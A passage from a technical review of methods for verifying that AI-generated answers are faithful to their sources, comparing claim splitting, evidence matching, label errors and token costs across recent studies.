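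Only 4 of the 50 disagreements came from errors in splitting the answer into claims. With these models, overly strict verdicts were much more common than the faulty claim lists that hurt earlier pipelines.

### Splitting as part of a model's reasoning

A model can also split a text while it reasons, without a separate extraction call. Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025), in *CLATTER*, instructed models to follow three steps in one response:

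1. Split the text into smaller claims.
2. For each claim, look for evidence in the source and decide whether the source supports it, contradicts it or does neither.
3. Accept the text only if the source supports every claim.

The experiment compared this prompt with a plain request to judge whether the text was consistent with the source, using the same model, text and source for both. The datasets contained statements from search-engine answers (ClaimVerify), long answers to questions (LFQA) and dialogue summaries (TofuEval). The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

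| Model | ClaimVerify | LFQA | TofuEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | +5.0 | +2.6 | +9.6 | +5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +6.0 | +3.8 | +5.8 | +5.2 |
| o4-mini | +7.0 | +1.0 | +1.4 | +3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.8 | −1.8 | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Four models not trained to reason (average) | +4.9 | +3.2 | −2.3 | +1.9 |

The four reasoning models gained 3.8 points on average. The instructions did more than split the text, so this result may not contradict those on ClearFacts. To separate the effects, Eliav and colleagues added the instructions one at a time, using 100 examples from each dataset and all eight models. Averaged across the datasets, accuracy was 74.1% with the plain prompt and 73.3% with splitting alone. It rose to 75.0% when models also had to distinguish contradicted claims from unmentioned ones, and to 76.4% when they had to find evidence for each claim.

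So splitting the answer into claims didn't help on its own, and the gain came with the closer reading of the source. Splitting may still have helped with that reading, because evidence is easier to find for a short claim. The experiment can't show whether it did, because it never tested the search for evidence without splitting. A team could test this by asking a model to quote the passage behind each sentence of an answer before judging it.

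Two of the researchers also read the reasoning of QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 on 40 texts. With the plain prompt, the models already divided each text into about 1.6 claims on average, compared with about 3 with the instructions. The share of claims for which they correctly identified the evidence, or its absence, rose from about 70% with the plain prompt to at least 97% with the instructions. The share of correct verdicts on individual claims rose from 85% to 90% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 90% to 99% for QwQ.

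These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the strongest gained the least. A late-2026 model may search for evidence thoroughly without being told to, which would make the benefit even smaller.

### Extractors trained to suit a verifier

If some verifiers do better with small claims and others with larger ones, an extractor could learn how finely to split. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) began by measuring how confident different verifiers were about claims of different sizes. Given retrieved passages, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was most confident about claims with one fact, while a smaller model trained for fact-checking was most confident about claims with four.

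DyDecomp is a small program trained to decide whether to split each claim in two or leave it alone. Its training rewarded splits after which the verifier's confidence rose. On claims from PerplexityAI with two or four facts, accuracy was on average 12 percentage points higher with DyDecomp than with other ways of splitting.

The verifier's confidence was an unreliable guide to its accuracy on claims from ChatGPT. On claims with four facts, the Llama verifier was most confident with DyDecomp, but it was only 65% accurate, compared with 81% to 89% with the other methods. Lu and colleagues attribute such cases to the verifier's limits. If a verifier is too readily confident about short claims, splitting will raise its confidence even when its verdicts get worse.

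Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, rewarded correct verdicts instead. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 13,700 claim lists generated by a model fifty times larger. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for using the correct format, for producing claims that led to an accurate verdict from MiniCheck, and for meeting a checklist of claim qualities, such as keeping all necessary conditions. The resulting model, DAD, had the best average across six test settings.

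| Extractor | Claims per text | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt | 22.9 | 64.3% | 65.5% |
| VeriScore prompt | 8.3 | 69.6% | 69.8% |
| DyDecomp | 1.7 | 64.7% | 65.9% |
| DAD | 8.1 | 71.4% | 71.8% |

DyDecomp's low result isn't a fair measure of how well it splits answers into claims, because it was tested with a different verifier, its original one. Its F1 on BingChat is also misleading. DyDecomp scored 67.6% to DAD's 59.2%, but it accepted 94% of supported answers and caught only 8% of unsupported ones. DAD accepted 61% of supported answers and caught 50% of unsupported ones.

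Neither team's main comparison includes a check without splitting, so the gains show only that some ways of splitting are better than others. Hu and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison, since they used the same MiniCheck verifier and two of the same datasets. MiniCheck's balanced accuracy was 56.8% on FELM and 52.2% on BingChat without splitting, and 56.4% and 55.5% with DAD's claims. The searches and text preparation differed, but there is no sign that training the extractor produced a large advantage over not splitting.

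A partial version of DAD gives similar evidence. When Magomere and colleagues skipped the training on example lists and rewarded only format and accurate verdicts, the extractor learned to split less. On single sentences from PerplexityAI, it went from 2.0 claims per sentence before training to 1.5 after, and F1 rose from 67.5% to 72.7%. The full method produced 2.4 claims per sentence and reached 73.2%, only 0.5 points higher. But the version that split less did worse on FELM than the untrained model, so what it learned didn't transfer well to other texts.

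A trained extractor can also depend on its verifier. DAD's F1 on BingChat fell to 18.7% when ClearCheck replaced MiniCheck as the verifier. A company that trains an extractor would have to retest it, and possibly retrain it, after changing verifiers.

### Errors in the human labels

Many of the differences between splitting and not splitting are only a few points, so errors in the human labels could change the conclusions. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) reviewed 1,749 labeled claims and found that 117 (6.7%) had the wrong label and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. The paper's ClearFacts dataset contains these claims with the wrong labels corrected and the ambiguous claims removed.

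Cleaning up the labels raised the models' scores but hardly changed their ranking. For example, the macro F1 of Llama-3.3-70B rose from 66.9% to 78.1%, and that of Qwen2.5-32B from 68.9% to 81.2%. A team using imperfect labels may therefore correctly identify the better of two models, but it will badly misjudge how often that model is wrong.

Random label errors do little harm to a comparison of two checkers. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong, independently of the checkers' verdicts, the measured difference in their accuracy is the true difference times (1 − 2*e*). With *e* at 6.7%, a true gap of 4 points would appear as about 3.5.

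Errors that favor one method are more serious. An annotator who reads a sentence as a whole may overlook a small exaggeration, and so may a model that judges the whole sentence. A checker that examines each part will notice the exaggeration, but its correct verdict will be scored as wrong because it disagrees with the annotator's label. The 23 flawed claims or labels that Liu and colleagues found in their sample are errors of this kind, and the cleanup had not removed them.

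The cleanup may have introduced a bias of its own. On the ambiguous claims, the five general-purpose models reported here scored only 7.5% to 13.5% against the original labels, much worse than guessing. Such low scores suggest that the researchers found these claims largely by looking for cases where models disagreed with the labels. If those models judged each claim whole, the corrected dataset would tend to agree with whole-claim judging.

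Labels can also be accurate but measure something different from what the checker measures. In their October 2026 comparison of faithfulness and factual correctness, Valjakka and colleagues also found that even strong models apply the same instructions differently. Given the same faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 381 acceptable answers and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 84. Removing extra detail from answers judged under that prompt reduced the false alarm rate from 52.9% to 23.2%.

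A similar mismatch affects the BingChat results. Hu and colleagues counted an answer as unsupported only if annotators had marked one of its claims as *refuted*. An answer could therefore be labeled "supported" even if the evidence didn't mention one of its claims. Their verifiers had only two verdicts and would normally reject such a claim. The more claims an extractor lists, the more likely the verifier is to find one without evidence and fail an answer labeled "supported". This difference in definitions, rather than poor splitting, may explain part of GPT-4o-mini's sharp drop in performance with 58 claims per answer.

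### Right verdicts and located errors

Almost all these experiments compare a checker's single verdict on each text with a single label. This is enough to rank checkers, but it doesn't measure whether a checker finds the actual error. The pharmacist who has to correct the tablet answer needs to know where the error is.

*MiniCheck* advises against splitting sentences into claims to improve accuracy. However, its models return only a score, so the paper suggests checking individual claims as one way to find which part of a sentence caused a rejection. The hand analysis of CLATTER is unusual in measuring whether the verdicts on individual claims were right, but it covered only 40 texts.

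Checking whole sentences already locates errors to some extent. The evidence from WiCE, ClearFacts and the MiniCheck benchmark is mostly against splitting short statements further, not against checking a long answer one sentence at a time. In the tablet example, a sentence-level check should reject both sentences. The second contains only the advice about food, so rejecting it already identifies the error. The first combines a correct dose, a correct interval and a wrong daily maximum, so a claim list would save the pharmacist some work by showing which of the three is wrong.

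A developer could therefore judge each sentence first and split only those that fail. On ClearFacts, Qwen3.5-122B caught about 96% of unsupported claims with or without splitting, so judging sentences first would probably miss few errors that full splitting would catch, at least in short statements provided with their evidence. If every claim from a rejected sentence then passes, a person should read the original sentence before overturning the rejection, because the extractor may have dropped the faulty detail.

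## Experiments on which text to split and what evidence to show

All the comparisons of split and whole answers left the source unsplit. A developer can also split the source, as DeepEval does by listing its facts, and can choose how much of the source to show the verifier for each claim. Two studies from 2026 tested these choices.

### Four ways to judge the same answer

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compares four prompts for judging an answer in a single model call. The model receives a question, a reference answer and the answer to judge, and labels that answer "supported", "partially supported" or "unsupported".

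| Design | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Answer split | List the answer's claims and check each one against the reference |
| Whole | Judge correctness, completeness and unsupported detail without listing claims |
| Reference split | List the reference's claims and check whether the answer covers each one |
| Both split | Make both lists and do both checks |

An answer that is correct but leaves out part of the reference counts as partially supported. This is stricter than faithfulness, which doesn't require an answer to repeat everything in its source.

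Zhang built the labels from three existing collections, taking 200 questions from each and pairing every question with two answers, for 400 rows per collection. One of the two answers is always an exact copy of the reference, labeled supported. The other depends on the collection:

- **TruthfulQA** has questions that invite common misconceptions. The second answer is a wrong one from the collection, labeled unsupported.
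- **ASQA** has ambiguous questions with several correct answers, depending on the interpretation. The second answer covers the first half of the interpretations and is labeled partially supported.
- **QAMPARI** has questions whose answers are lists. The second answer is the first half of the list, labeled partially supported.

One ASQA question is when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference gives 28 July 1923 for the bridge and 26 October 1928 for its arch. The partial answer gives only the 1923 date.

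Copies of the reference were easy to recognize, and every design labeled at least 94% of them correctly. The designs differed mainly on the other half of the rows. These are the accuracies on ASQA, where a judge that called every answer supported would score 50%:

| Judge | Answer split | Whole | Reference split | Both split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 90.0% |
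| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 80.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% | 81.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Tokens per call, Opus 4.6 | 570 | 493 | 631 | 852 |

Splitting the answer used more tokens than judging it whole and was less accurate with all four judges. GPT-4.1 identified 16% of the incomplete answers when it split the answer and 87% when it split the reference. With Opus 4.6, splitting the reference used 28% more tokens than judging the whole answer and was 12.5 points more accurate.

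On QAMPARI, judging the whole answer was at least 99% accurate with every judge, so splitting could barely improve accuracy. Splitting the answer was 93% to 98% accurate and used 42% to 61% more tokens, mostly because the model had to write out long lists. Splitting the reference matched the accuracy of whole-answer judging but used 63% to 69% more tokens.

Splitting both texts did worse on ASQA than splitting only the reference, which is surprising because the model had the same instruction to look for missing content. Zhang doesn't identify a cause. The second task may have distracted the model from the first. The output format may also matter, because every prompt puts the verdict before the claim lists. Depending on the design, 67% to 81% of the outputs consisted only of this structured record, and a model that followed the order would have given its verdict before writing any list. The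 experiment may therefore show more about how a prompt directs a model's attention than about whether working through a written list helps. Results could differ for a pipeline that extracts claims in a separate call, because it has the lists before it reaches a verdict.

### Omissions and contradictions

A list of the answer's claims can't reveal an omission because the missing content isn't on it. Suppose the source supports every claim in a complete answer. If someone deletes half the claims, the source still supports the rest, so the share of supported claims stays at 100% and a logical AND still passes the answer. In the bridge example, the list would contain only the claim that construction began on 28 July 1923, which the reference supports. Opus 4.6 returned "supported" when it split the answer.

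A model that splits only the answer into claims can still detect an omission while reading the reference. Opus 4.6 did so for 55.5% of the incomplete ASQA answers, but the list of claims did not help it.

Checking a list of the reference's claims has the opposite weakness, because it can miss unsupported claims that the answer adds. A verifier that goes through the facts in the medicine leaflet will catch the answer's wrong limit of four tablets when it reaches the leaflet's limit of three, but no fact in the leaflet will lead it to the unsupported advice about food. An answer could repeat the whole leaflet, add an invented dose for children, and pass. Zhang didn't build any rows with a complete answer plus an invented addition, so the high scores for splitting the reference don't show whether that design catches one. This is a serious gap for checking faithfulness, since baseless information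 was more common than conflict in RAGTruth.

The ASQA comparison was also somewhat unfair to splitting the answer, because the whole-answer prompt names completeness as a criterion and the main splitting prompt doesn't. Zhang tested another version of the splitting prompt that asks for "factual accuracy and completeness". On 50 ASQA rows, Opus 4.6 still scored 78% with it, compared with 88% to 94% for three whole-answer prompts. However, the steps in that version still covered only the claims in the answer, so none of them checked for completeness.

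Contradictions are different because the answer states them, so they appear on its list of claims. On TruthfulQA, splitting the answer was slightly more accurate than judging it whole:

| Judge | Answer split | Whole | Reference split | Both split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5% | 97.0% | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 96.8% | 97.3% | 98.0% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 96.3% | 93.0% | 95.5% | 96.8% |
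| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 94.5% | not tested | not tested |

Splitting the answer also used 8 to 28 fewer tokens per call than judging it whole. The difference in accuracy is convincing only for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.6. With each, splitting did better on 12 questions and worse on none. For Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1, the difference comes from four questions each.

In one example, the question asks which side of the road to drive on. The reference says it depends on the country, and the wrong answer says the right-hand side. Opus 4.6 called this answer partially supported when it judged the whole text, but unsupported when it split either the answer or the reference. Splitting the reference works here because a misconception leaves out what the reference says as well as contradicting it.

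### Looser labels and longer sources

The ranking on ASQA depends on whether an omission should count as an error. Zhang relabeled 60 rows by hand, 20 from each collection, and agreed with the original labels on 51. The nine disagreements were all ASQA answers originally labeled partially supported that Zhang considered supported. For instance, one question asks when the states ratified the 13th Amendment, and the answer gives December 6, 1865. The reference also mentions when the amendment was passed, which the question didn't ask for.

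These are the numbers of correct verdicts out of 60 under each set of labels:

| Judge | Labels | Answer split | Whole | Reference split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Original | 53 | 55 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Zhang's | 54 | 52 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Original | 49 | 50 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1 | Zhang's | 54 | 53 | 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | Original | 48 | 50 | 55 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | Zhang's | 55 | 53 | 52 |

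The ranking reverses with all three judges. With Opus 4.6, splitting the reference fell from 59 correct verdicts to 50 under the new labels, so it had called all nine disputed answers incomplete. Splitting the answer beats judging it whole by only one or two rows under these labels, which one person assigned, possibly after seeing the judges' verdicts. The reversal shows that the choice of standard matters, but not which design best judges factual support.

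Zhang also tested answers that Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each wrote to 50 ASQA questions. Zhang labeled the 100 full answers supported and labeled shortened versions, meant to contain the first third of each answer, partially supported. Both labels are unreliable. Nobody checked whether the full answers covered the reference, and 25 of the "shortened" answers were the complete text with an extra period. A judge that gives identical content the same verdict will get one answer wrong in each of those 25 pairs, so its accuracy can't exceed 87.5%.

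On this set, splitting the reference lost most of its advantage. With Opus 4.6 as the judge, it was one point more accurate than judging the whole answer, but with the other two judges it was 5.5 to 7.5 points less accurate. It accepted only 19% to 36% of the full answers. Some of the answers it rejected probably omitted part of the reference, but a user might still have found them adequate.

The problem would be greater with retrieved documents. An ASQA reference is a short example of a good answer, so it is reasonable to expect another answer to cover it. A source document can be much longer than any answer should be. Suppose a leaflet contains 40 facts and a user asks only about the dose. A good answer might include only three of them, and a check against the whole leaflet would report the other 37 as omissions. Zhang's experiment doesn't test how to pick out the omissions that matter,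 which may be the hardest part.

### Matching evidence to each part of a claim

Zhang's judges saw the complete reference in every design. When the source consists of several news articles, the developer also has to choose which passages to put beside each claim. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) tested this choice with Twitter rumors from five breaking news events.

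They selected 399 rumors that combined several facts and had GPT-3.5 split them with FActScore's method, which gave 1,169 parts after manual review. Annotators read news articles published within two days of each event, labeled every part true, false or unverified, and marked the fewest sentences needed to justify the label. On 300 parts that all three annotators labeled, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.81.

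Qwen3-14B, a small open model, then judged whether each complete rumor was true or false. In the baseline, it received the unsplit rumor and all the evidence once. In the other conditions, it also received the parts, with one of two kinds of evidence:

- **Repeated evidence:** the full evidence appears again after every part.
- **Matched evidence:** only the sentences that annotators marked for a part appear after it.

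The parts came with the annotators' labels, model-predicted labels, or no labels. Macro F1 here averages over true and false rumors.

| Evidence | Labels on the parts | Macro F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All evidence once, rumor not split | (none) | 0.564 | 60.7% |
| Repeated | Annotators' | 0.587 | 61.2% |
| Matched | Annotators' | 0.627 | 65.6% |
| Repeated | None | 0.581 | 62.6% |
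| Matched | None | 0.549 | 62.2% |
| Repeated | Predicted by Qwen3-14B | 0.434 | 44.1% |
| Matched | Predicted by Qwen3-14B | 0.596 | 64.3% |

With the annotators' labels, matched evidence raised F1 from 0.564 to 0.627. A real pipeline doesn't have a human verdict on each part, so this result is best read as an upper limit. Without the labels, matched evidence gave no clear gain over leaving the rumor whole, since F1 was lower and balanced accuracy was only slightly higher.

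Even correct labels on the parts don't settle whether a rumor is true. One rumor reported that a Germanwings jet carrying 148 people had crashed in southern France on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. Annotators labeled the number false because the articles gave 144 passengers and six crew. The rumor as a whole still counts as true, because the crash and the route were correct. A faithfulness check that requires every part to be true would reject it, so the experiment uses a looser standard than a pharmacist would want.

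With predicted labels, F1 fell to 0.596 for matched evidence and 0.434 for repeated evidence. Balanced accuracy with repeated evidence was below the 50% expected from guessing. The parts probably made results worse there because a wrong label is harder to correct when the relevant sentence could be anywhere in several articles than when it is directly below the label.

However, the results with predicted labels come from a much smaller test set, with about 55 rumors compared with about 274 for the results with the annotators' labels. The figure of 55 is inferred from the published percentages, which fit a set of 78 rumors before Akhter and colleagues excluded those labeled unverified. The fall from 0.627 to 0.596 could easily be due to chance or to differences between the two sets of rumors. The fall to 0.434 is much larger but still depends on only about 16 false rumors.

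The prompts with repeated evidence were also very long. The prompt for a rumor with three parts included the same evidence three times, and the researchers cut off anything beyond 40,960 tokens. Length can't be the whole explanation, since equally long prompts scored 0.587 with the annotators' labels and 0.581 with none. But no condition showed the evidence once alongside a list of the parts, as Ragas's verifier prompt does, so we can infer little about that arrangement from the poor result for repeated evidence.

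Two other collections had no matched evidence, so Akhter and colleagues could test only repeated evidence without labels. On 1,181 claims from MMM-Fact, which have six to ten sources each, splitting lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. On 163 claims about COVID-19, F1 fell from 0.737 to 0.725, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Abstaining and confident errors

Akhter and colleagues also used a graph neural network, a smaller model trained on the connections between tweets and news articles, to label the parts. It was considerably worse at this than Qwen3-14B, but its labels led to almost the same final results. The counts in this table were calculated from the published rates for 240 test parts.

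| | Qwen3-14B | Graph network |
|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 on the parts | 56.9% | 45.8% |
| Parts labeled "unverified" | 15.8% | 35.0% |
| Parts labeled "false" | 58 | 13 |
| "False" labels that were wrong | 42 | 11 |
| False parts correctly identified | 16 of 51 | 2 of 51 |
| Final F1, matched evidence | 0.596 | 0.584 |
| Final F1, repeated evidence | 0.434 | 0.442 |

The researchers' explanation is that the graph network often chose "unverified", which did less harm than a confident error. Suppose a predictor wrongly labels the part about a crash in southern France as false. That label gives the model judging the whole rumor a reason to reject its central fact. An "unverified" label gives no such reason, and if the model is shown matched evidence, it can use the sentence about the crash to judge that part.

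This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The two predictors differ in many ways besides how often they abstain, and the graph network's final F1 had a standard deviation of 0.12 across runs. With repeated evidence, abstaining didn't prevent the collapse. The published figures are also inconsistent, since the rates in the error analysis imply 51 false parts in the test set, while the dataset description implies about 21.

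Abstaining can also leave errors undetected. The graph network identified only two of the 51 false parts, which would be unacceptable for a tool meant to find errors. Whether an abstention is safe depends on how the next step handles it. Under DeepEval's default, an "idk" verdict on "up to four tablets a day" would let the claim pass.

### Source facts or the original passages

Zhang's result for splitting the reference doesn't support DeepEval's source-fact step, even though both methods make a list from the source. Zhang's prompt uses the list to check whether the answer covers each item. DeepEval uses its list only to check the answer's claims, so it can't detect omissions.

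The experiment on rumors is closer to what DeepEval does, because matched evidence also replaces a long source with a short selection. It may support choosing relevant passages for each claim, but it doesn't show that a model should rewrite the source as facts. The annotators copied sentences from the articles and knew which part they were checking. A model that extracts source facts in advance can't choose them based on which details the answer gets wrong, and each fact it misses lowers the chance of catching an error, as in the calculation for a chain of steps.

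Missing source content can lower a checker's accuracy. In one of the smaller tests, Zhang cut ASQA references after their first sentence and kept the original labels. Accuracy fell by 20 to 24 points for both Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1, whether they split the answer or judged it whole. The size of the drop isn't an estimate for real pipelines, because a competent extractor would lose much less than everything after the first sentence.

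Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test in *Atomic Inference for NLI with Generated Facts as Atoms*. They used short passages, each paired with a one-sentence statement that the passage implies, contradicts or leaves open. GPT-3 listed the facts in each passage, and a small classifier compared the statement with the whole passage, each of its sentences, or each listed fact.

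| What the classifier compared with the statement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole passage | 58.5% |
| Each sentence separately | 57.7% |
| Each extracted fact separately | 54.9% |
| Each extracted fact, plus one written with the statement in view | 57.4% |
| The same facts, after training the classifier on extracted facts | 60.7% |

Using extracted facts without special training lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. One passage about an album shows two reasons. The first list of facts left out the singer and the orchestra, and no single fact contained both the chart position and the year in the statement that the album reached number 23 in 1992. When GPT-3 was shown the statement before listing facts, it wrote one fact with both details. Across the test set, facts written this way recovered 2.5 of the 3.6 points. A developer could similarly show the source extractor the answer's claims, although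 this might bias the model toward writing facts that agree with them.

Asking the model to add missing facts to its own list worked less well, partly because it invented some. Training the classifier on extracted facts made it more accurate than using the whole passage, but not on every kind of text. On a collection with passages of up to 2,000 characters, the trained version scored 49.1%, compared with 53.7% for the whole passage. The models are also far weaker than current ones, and the classifier was given only one fact at a time, whereas DeepEval's verifier gets the complete list and can combine facts.

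Two studies suggest keeping the original text beside the extracted facts. *A Graph-based Verification Framework for Fact-Checking* (2025) represents evidence as a graph of connected facts. Removing the graph lowered accuracy, especially for claims that required evidence from four places. Using the graph without the text also lowered accuracy, because the graph had lost some of the text's information. *GraphCheck* (2025) also gives the verifier both the text and a graph. Facts missing from the graph had little effect on short texts, where the model could rely on the original, but a graph without the key facts could mislead it.

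*VeriFact*, the system for hospital records rather than the extraction method of the same name, gives its verifier only statements taken from the record. On model-written summaries, its verdicts agreed with doctors' labels 92.7% of the time when the statements were full sentences and 88.8% when they were atomic claims. This doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the source, because the researchers always split the summary and the record the same way. Full sentences may also have given the verifier more evidence, because it received up to 50 statements in either case and a sentence held about 2.2 times as much information as an atomic claim. Agreement rose with the number of statements and was still rising at 50, which suggests that missing evidence caused some of the errors.

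A tool can also lose context when it cuts the source into sentences without rewriting them. *FIZZ* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) compared claims from news summaries with single sentences of the article. If no sentence supported a claim, it tried groups of up to three neighboring sentences, which raised balanced accuracy from 69.3% to 71.0%. Replacing pronouns with names in both the article and the summary helped more, raising balanced accuracy from 64.8% to 69.2% without grouping. This kind of rewriting keeps every sentence of the source, so it may offer some of the clarity of extracted facts with less risk of omission. However, *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries* (Glover, Fancellu and colleagues, 2022) found that more context improved results on some datasets but not on others.

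No published experiment seems to settle whether current tools work best when the verifier sees the original passages, the extracted source facts, or both. Such an experiment would use long retrieved documents and a recent model, and would test all three options on the same answer claims and human labels. A team that already has a few hundred labeled claims could run it. The team should count missed contradictions separately from false alarms, since a dropped source fact can cause either.

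## Measured cost in calls, tokens and time

The text the verifier reads also affects the price of a check. Model providers charge by the token, at a higher rate for the text a model writes (output) than for the text it reads (input).

### A worked example

Suppose a 400-token answer is based on a 4,000-token source. The extractor writes 20 claims of 25 tokens each, each verdict takes 30 tokens, and a list of source facts takes 1,500 tokens. These figures leave out the instructions in each prompt and any reasoning the model writes first.

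| Design | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the whole answer | 1 | 4,400 | 30 | $9.10 |
| Extract claims, then give all verdicts in one call | 2 | 4,900 | 1,100 | $20.80 |
| The same, with source facts in place of the source | 3 | 6,400 | 2,600 | $38.80 |
| Extract claims, then make one call per claim | 21 | 80,900 | 1,100 | $172.80 |

The last design is expensive because the verifier reads the source 20 times. The costs use Claude Sonnet 5.5's late-2026 rates of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, as listed in Anthropic's *Pricing*. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much, and GPT-6 Luna costs a twentieth as much. Output costs five times as much as input for all four models, so the designs' relative costs don't change.

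Splitting the answer and checking all the claims in one call would cost 11% more than judging the whole answer if only input is counted, and 2.3 times as much with output included, because the model has to write out the claims and verdicts. The gap was much smaller in Zhang's tests on short answers, where splitting raised Opus 4.6's token use on ASQA by 16%. Reasoning can widen the gap again. With 500 tokens of reasoning in every call, the cheapest design would cost $14.10 per 1,000 answers and the most expensive $277.80.

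The most expensive design can be faster than a cheaper one, because separate calls can run at the same time, while a model writes the tokens within each call one after another. With one call per claim, a user waits for 500 tokens of claims and then a single 30-token verdict, or 530 tokens in total. That total rises to 1,100 if one call returns all the verdicts, because it writes 600 tokens in sequence after the claims.

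### Reusing the source

At Sonnet 5.5's rates, extracting a list of facts from the source costs 2.3 cents. The verifier then reads the 1,500-token list instead of the 4,000-token source, which saves 0.5 cents per answer if one call returns all the verdicts. At that rate, the list pays for itself with the fifth answer about the same source. Checking 100 answers costs $1.60 with the list and $2.08 without it. If the verifier makes one call per claim, the list saves 10 cents per answer and pays for itself with the first answer.

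*Prompt caching* makes the list less useful. The provider stores the processed source for a short time and charges less when a later prompt begins with the same text. For Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and a tenth of the normal price to read it again. With one call per claim, 19 of the 20 verdict calls can read the source from the cache, and the cost per 1,000 answers falls from $172.80 to $38.00. The source has to come first in the prompt, and the other calls have to wait until the first call has stored it.

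If many answers about one source arrive close together, the provider can cache whichever text the verifier reads. The list of facts then saves only 0.05 cents per answer and needs 35 answers to pay for itself. If the answers arrive hours apart, the cache expires but the team still has its list, which again pays for itself with the fifth answer. Missing one contradiction because the list dropped a source fact could easily outweigh these savings.

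Anthropic also halves its prices for batches of requests that don't need an immediate response. The discount suits an overnight audit, but not a chatbot whose answers need checking before a customer reads them.

### Grouping dependent claims

Another way to save calls is to check fewer, larger claims. In September 2026, Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *MedSNIP*, tested this on medical answers. Their unit is the *snippet*, a group of clauses that a reader needs together in order to judge them. Six annotators grouped 5,755 atomic claims from 276 answers into 2,524 snippets, following six patterns:

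| Pattern | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A. Properties of one subject | Merge | The factors that determine a safe dose of Advil |
| B. Cause or condition | Merge | Clozapine is for patients whom two other antipsychotics have failed |
| C. Conclusion and its reasons | Merge | "Option B is the correct answer" and the treatment it refers to |
| D. Standalone fact | Keep separate | The meaning of a negative hepatitis A test |
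| E. Change of subject | Keep separate | A drug's ingredients, then its overdose risk |
| F. Different facts about one subject | Keep separate | Two unrelated facts about the same drug |

Under pattern F, annotators also separated a false claim from the true ones around it, which they could do because they saw doctors' true-or-false labels. A pipeline doesn't have those labels, so the human snippets are an optimistic test of grouping. The automated version either extracts atomic claims and groups them in a second call, or writes snippets directly in one call.

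In the main experiment, the verifier saw only the claim or snippet and judged it from its own knowledge. The results therefore concern medical truth, not faithfulness to a source. The table gives the F1 score for finding false items.

| Verifier | Atomic claims | Human snippets | Extracted, then grouped | Written directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.321 | 0.431 | 0.429 | 0.418 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.340 | 0.389 | 0.350 | 0.377 |
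| GPT-4o | 0.344 | 0.401 | 0.301 | 0.317 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.344 | 0.401 | 0.330 | 0.366 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.316 | 0.331 | 0.235 | 0.280 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.238 | 0.278 | 0.201 | 0.212 |

Human snippets helped every verifier. With automatic snippets, only GPT-5.4 improved significantly, and four of the six verifiers did worse on extracted-then-grouped snippets than on atomic claims.

Part of the gain may arise because F1 depends on the share of items that are false. Between 6.5% and 10% of the atomic claims were false, depending on the type of question, compared with 13.6% of the human snippets, because one false claim can make a whole snippet false. A checker that catches half the false items and wrongly flags 12% of the true ones has an F1 of 0.35 when 8% of items are false and 0.44 when 13.6% are. The study's other two collections don't have this problem because each text has one label,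 however the pipeline splits it. Extracting and then grouping claims raised GPT-5.4's F1 from 0.694 to 0.720 on MedHallu and left it at 0.672 on HealthFC. Iqbal and colleagues attribute these smaller gains to the texts being shorter, so there is less to group.

Clearer wording also explains some of the improvement. Rewriting atomic claims to stand alone, without grouping them, recovered 94% of the gain on patterns that stay separate and 26% of the gain on merged patterns.

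Showing the verifier the question and the full answer, for interpretation only, helped more than grouping did. With this context, GPT-5.4 scored 0.475 on the largest part of the collection with either atomic claims or human snippets, compared with 0.433 for human snippets without it. Verifying the whole collection with this context cost $17.79 for human snippets and $27.23 for atomic claims, not counting the annotators' work in making the snippets.

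### When grouping saves money

Iqbal and colleagues also calculated the total cost of automatic grouping, using GPT-5.4 as the verifier and six models for extraction and grouping.

| Model that extracts and groups | Change in total cost | Change in verification cost | Cost of extraction and grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | −34.1% | −35.3% | $0.20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −24.8% | −26.0% | $0.21 |
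| Gemma-4-31B | −21.3% | −22.6% | $0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −18.9% | −19.1% | $0.03 |
| GPT-4o | −8.8% | −33.3% | $5.79 |
| GPT-5.4 | +19.1% | −54.3% | $23.63 |

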